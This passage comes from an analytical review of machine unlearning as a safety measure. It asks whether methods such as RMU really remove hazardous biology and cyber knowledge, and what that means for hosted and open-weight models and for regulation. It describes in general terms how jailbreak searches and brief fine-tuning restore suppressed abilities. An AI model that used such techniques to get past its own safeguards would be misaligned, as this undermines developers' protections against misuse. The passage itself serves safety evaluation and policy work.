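The best-known claim is in the first version of the WMDP paper, from March 2024, where Li and colleagues wrote that "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge" that malicious users need. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a question despite its refusal training. Besides the multiple-choice scores, the researchers had two kinds of evidence for a forerunner of RMU. Simple classifiers trained to read the correct answers from the model's internal activity did only slightly better than guessing. An automated prompt search on one biology question and one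 cybersecurity question made the original model answer within 50 steps, while the edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

Two failed searches prove little. If the search would succeed on a share $p$ of all such questions, it fails on two random ones with probability

$$(1-p)^2$$

which stays above 5 per cent until $p$ reaches 78 per cent. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, the 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues, found that jailbreaks with a reputation for failing against unlearning could work when testers applied them carefully. Training on ten unrelated examples also restored most hazardous abilities after RMU. Li and colleagues had made their claim about models that a company hosts, and had written that their method does not prevent relearning in open models. But a model that recovers this easily almost certainly did not lack the knowledge.

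Later method papers still write of removal, though some now qualify it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (May 2026) calls the durable removal of hazardous knowledge a safety-critical requirement and reports that existing methods fail when the weights are compressed to four bits. Fan and colleagues, however, saw no recovery on WMDP when they rounded the weights of a model edited with NPO. The May paper tests only multiple-choice questions and does not present its own method as a complete solution. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) describes unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge but adds in the same sentence that such removal does not survive later training.

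In November, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reported WMDP accuracy close to chance. The same month, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported WMDP scores for two small models under the heading "malicious use prevention", though such scores don't show whether the edit would prevent malicious use.

No leading developer appears to rest its safety case on unlearning. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, lists unlearning among "exploratory methods". It warns that training on small datasets may restore the lost abilities. It adds that developers rely more on measures that act after deployment because they can implement and assess these more reliably.

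In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models might help someone create biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three companies responded with stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. *Deep Ignorance* notes that OpenAI, for instance, chose to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. These companies therefore base their safety arguments on the assumption that a model may have hazardous knowledge, not on the claim that it has lost it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced its safety evidence as a set of tests covering safeguards, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) introduced its evidence as a set of tests covering risky behaviour and dual-use abilities.

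When companies speak of removal, they usually mean removal from the training data. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had "identified and removed potentially harmful information from the pretraining data", and gave the difficulty of unlearning as a reason. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists this work as an experiment, so the claim does not cover every model the company sells. OpenAI also reports filtering in its model card for gpt-oss, a model with public weights. But no developer had described its filtering methods when *Deep Ignorance* came out.

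The most strongly worded company claim concerns the removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that deleting a module removed an ability about as effectively as never training on the relevant data. Anthropic adds that none of its production models uses the modules and that it is not sure any ever will.

### Five claims of increasing strength

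A statement that a model no longer has some hazardous knowledge can mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model fails direct questions | Scores close to those of a never-trained control, for both multiple-choice and free answers |
| It fails indirect questions | The same for rewordings, translations, related facts and conversations, with the original model's results for comparison |
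| It withstands determined prompting | Fresh searches against the edited model by testers who know the method, with many tries per question |
| It withstands further training | Retraining with many settings and kinds of data, including unrelated data, on both the edited model and a control |
| It holds no more than a never-trained model | No recovery of held-out facts by any method, and no difference from the control in internal tests |

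In published results, RMU brings WMDP biology scores near chance, which comes close to supporting the claim about direct questions. However, Fan and colleagues found that some free-form answers were still correct after RMU. Without a control, it is unclear how many of those answers a model could have produced from ordinary biology knowledge.

For indirect questions, a developer could claim that a particular method has removed hazardous knowledge, as tested with a particular set of prompts. RMU, for example, withstood Jang and colleagues' rewordings and Pan and Wang's conversations, while ELM failed when unrelated text came before the question. Wei, Niu and colleagues tested related questions using ordinary encyclopaedia facts, so their results do not show how easily a user could piece together hazardous ones.

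The evidence isn't good enough to claim that any edit withstands determined prompting. Feng and colleagues' criticism casts doubt on the best-known attack on RMU, but it doesn't show that a model edited with RMU would resist a better one.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that dozens of steps of further, hostile training have consistently undone even the best unlearning methods. Bengio and colleagues say this takes fewer than 100 examples. Models trained on filtered data resist much longer, though not indefinitely.

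No edited language model has met the standard of holding no more of the targeted knowledge than a model never trained on it. Shankar and colleagues call this "true forgetting" and find that none of the families of methods in their survey achieves it. Deeb and Roger's tests on held-out facts support this finding. A model trained on filtered data meets the standard by construction, but only to the extent that the filter caught all the relevant material.

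Even a model that meets this standard may not withstand further training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives examples in which a single training step brings back an ability although the developer had excluded the relevant data completely. A small invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose that ordinary training has taught a model a pattern $g(x)$, which is 1 or −1 for each question $x$. The correct answer is $s\,g(x)$, where $s$ is a sign, plus or minus, that is the same for every question. The model answers with $\theta\,g(x)$, and at release $\theta=0$, so the weights reveal nothing about $s$. One step of size 1 on a single question $x_1$, with half the squared error as the loss, gives

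$$\theta=0+s\,g(x_1)^2=s$$

and the model now answers every question correctly. The attacker supplied one missing fact, and permitted knowledge did the rest. In hazardous biology, the permitted knowledge would be general biology. A developer who plans to publish weights therefore has to test further training directly, however strong the evidence of removal.

### From invented authors to practical expertise

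Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from harmless targets. Whether it applies to hazardous knowledge depends on how the two differ, and the differences do not all support the same conclusion.

Hazardous knowledge is probably harder to remove than the facts about fictitious authors that TOFU adds through fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger's results with invented birthdays suggest. But TOFU also requires more precise removal than safety may, since a developer might accept a model losing nearly all its knowledge of advanced virology. RMU's poor results on TOFU may therefore be weak evidence of how useful it is against hazardous biology.

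Knowledge of a hazardous subject also lacks the clear boundary that knowledge of an invented author has. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that models may regenerate erased knowledge from related information.

Results with cartoon characters probably exaggerate the danger of partial recovery. A judge would still recognise a slightly wrong Mickey Mouse and count him as recovered, whereas a laboratory procedure with one wrong step may fail. For some other image targets, such as explicit pictures of real people, a single success can be enough to cause harm. Image and language methods also change different parts of different networks, so a recovery rate for one can't be used as an estimate for the other.

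Multiple-choice questions raise a different problem. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. This holds for a model that never learned the material, but not for an edited model if the edit has only disrupted how it chooses a letter. The check against 122 more sensitive questions doesn't rule this out, because those were multiple-choice too. Li and colleagues also argue, correctly, that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan, so a recovered score overstates the recovered danger.

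Practical work takes many steps, which can make an imperfect edit either more useful or less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has ten steps and that an edit lowers the model's chance of giving correct help with each one from 95 to 80 per cent. A novice who depends on the model for all ten steps succeeds with probability

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60\ \text{before the edit and}\ 0.8^{10}\approx 0.11\ \text{after it}$$

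if errors are independent and the novice can't detect them. A trained person who needs help with only one step goes from 95 to 80 per cent. The same edit nearly defeats the novice and hardly slows the expert. Bogen and colleagues describe the second situation, in which a user already has a recipe and the model explains a detail or supplies one missing piece that looks harmless by itself. A user who can check each result and ask again would also lose less than the calculation suggests.

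A failure to remove toy facts suggests that hazardous knowledge may also remain, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. To measure that risk, testers would need to compare how well people do realistic tasks with the edited model, with the original model, and with no model. WMDP scores cannot replace that comparison.

### Hosted models and released weights

Suppression has real value when the developer keeps the weights. Suppose that a prompt gets hazardous information out of an edited model once in 1,000 tries. If the host closes an account after 100 suspicious requests, each account has a chance of

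$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\ \text{per cent}$$

of succeeding. Someone with a copy of the weights can make 5,000 attempts unobserved and will almost certainly succeed. An attacker may open more accounts, so the benefit depends on how well the host checks who its customers are.

A host can also put filters around the model. Suppose the edit fails to suppress the knowledge on 20 per cent of an attacker's prompts and the output filter fails on 10 per cent. If the failures are independent, 2 per cent of prompts get past both. But if every prompt that defeats the filter also defeats the edit, 10 per cent get through and the edit adds nothing. The edit is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the filter. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still get past safeguards about half the time, so there is room for an edit to help.

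Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users the edited model and approved researchers the original. This would reduce the harm that unlearning does to vaccine developers and security engineers. Some hosts let customers train their own versions of a model, which gives attackers a way to restore the removed knowledge without having the weights. Li and colleagues suggest that the host apply unlearning after the customer's training, before it makes the model available. That could work because the host makes the last change to the model, but once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further.

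*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of a model with public weights must include malicious fine-tuning. It notes that open models tend to lag the leading closed ones by only several months.

According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They add that people who know how to fine-tune a model can often reverse edits that remove concepts such as violence or abuse from its internal representations. A claim that a concept has been removed from a public image model therefore needs evidence that the removal withstands further training, just as a claim about hazardous biology does.

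### Whether raising the cost is enough

Unlearning can be useful without removing all hazardous knowledge. Many people who might misuse a model have little skill, time or money, so an obstacle that stops some of them is worth having if it does little damage. Li and colleagues call unlearning one part of a larger solution that might also include screening orders for synthetic DNA. Glarou and Jaggi make the same argument for suppressing knowledge during the original training. They claim only that the method makes knowledge harder to acquire, and they measure how much harder.

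This case is strongest for hosted models, where each attacker has to get past the safeguards separately. With public weights, one skilled person can do the work for everyone. If retraining a model takes 80 hours and 1,000 people download the result, that is about five minutes of work per download. If retraining took twenty times as long, the figure would rise to about an hour and a half, which would deter few downloaders but might deter the person doing the retraining. That depends largely on whether the person needs scarce data or expertise, because a lack of either is harder to overcome than a lack of computing time.

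Attackers may also use other tools. According to a policy summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. Many of these tools require training to use, so they do not replace a chatbot that guides a beginner. But for an expert, editing a language model may block only one of several ways to get hazardous knowledge.

Shankar and colleagues hold that only true forgetting is a meaningful defence against the extraction of hazardous knowledge. That seems too strict for a hosted model, because suppression can stop casual users and slow down others. It may also be too lenient, since a model that never learned a hazardous fact can still use it if a user puts it in the prompt. Developers need to know how much help a particular kind of attacker can get, and comparing the model with one never trained on the hazardous material does not measure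 that.

### How the word "removed" affects policy

Critics accept that suppression can be useful but object to calling it removal. Bogen and colleagues quote an official scientific report for the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 that said "'Machine unlearning' can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including ones that could help people make bioweapons. A policymaker who reads this literally might treat an edited model as safe to release. Bogen and colleagues warn against expecting unlearning to produce a model that does "everything but X". They argue that general-purpose technology is hard to limit in this way, and compare such a model to a computer that runs every program except harmful ones, which no one can build.

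They recommend that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, rather than demand perfect results. This would avoid punishing developers for failing at something no one can do. The standard works less well for hazardous knowledge in models with public weights, because a developer could make every reasonable effort at unlearning and still release a model in which others can restore the knowledge within an hour. In that case, the reasonable step may be to filter the training data or keep the weights private.

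Official reports have since added caveats, but they still describe unlearning as removal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes unlearning algorithms both as "meant to actively suppress harmful capabilities" and as "a targeted way of removing harmful capabilities". The same entry warns that current algorithms can lack robustness and damage other abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open models from the same month, says unlearning could selectively erase high-risk knowledge while preserving useful abilities, though it calls such approaches early-stage.

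Instead of "removed", a developer could state more exactly that a model edited with RMU scores near chance on multiple-choice biology questions under ordinary prompting, and that a small amount of further training restores most of the original score. A regulator could then see that the edit suits a hosted model but does not justify releasing the weights.

### What laws and standards require

No law or standard in force in 2026 seems to require a provider to prove that a model has lost hazardous knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the main new laws as largely about transparency and risk management. In the European Union, a code of practice that supports the AI Act covers evaluations, risk assessment, security and incident reporting for the most advanced models. California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, and South Korea's law sets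 requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. A provider might cite unlearning as one of its measures under these rules, but the report mentions no test that the claim would have to pass. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the report's policy summary.

Developers' voluntary policies come closer to testing such claims. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them, all of which use capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous ability that call for new safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these policies commonly require an evaluation before the safeguards are added and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. This order matters for unlearning because if a developer tests the model only after the edit, a low score for dangerous ability could make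 the other safeguards look unnecessary.

The risk is greatest where the threshold is a benchmark score. According to the same report, xAI's framework bases its thresholds on scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. If such a benchmark is multiple-choice, an edit that only disrupts how the model picks a letter could lower its score below the threshold without removing its knowledge. Outside auditors might notice, but the report finds that external checks on these policies are still limited and that no standard form of audit exists.

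The European "right to be forgotten" is the legal duty that most resembles removal, though Bogen and colleagues note that its application to trained models is still disputed. In 2019, the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to keep certain links out of search results in the member states, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. The court thus accepted suppression where a company controlled access to the information. That reasoning could extend to a hosted model, but not to weights that anyone can download and retrain.
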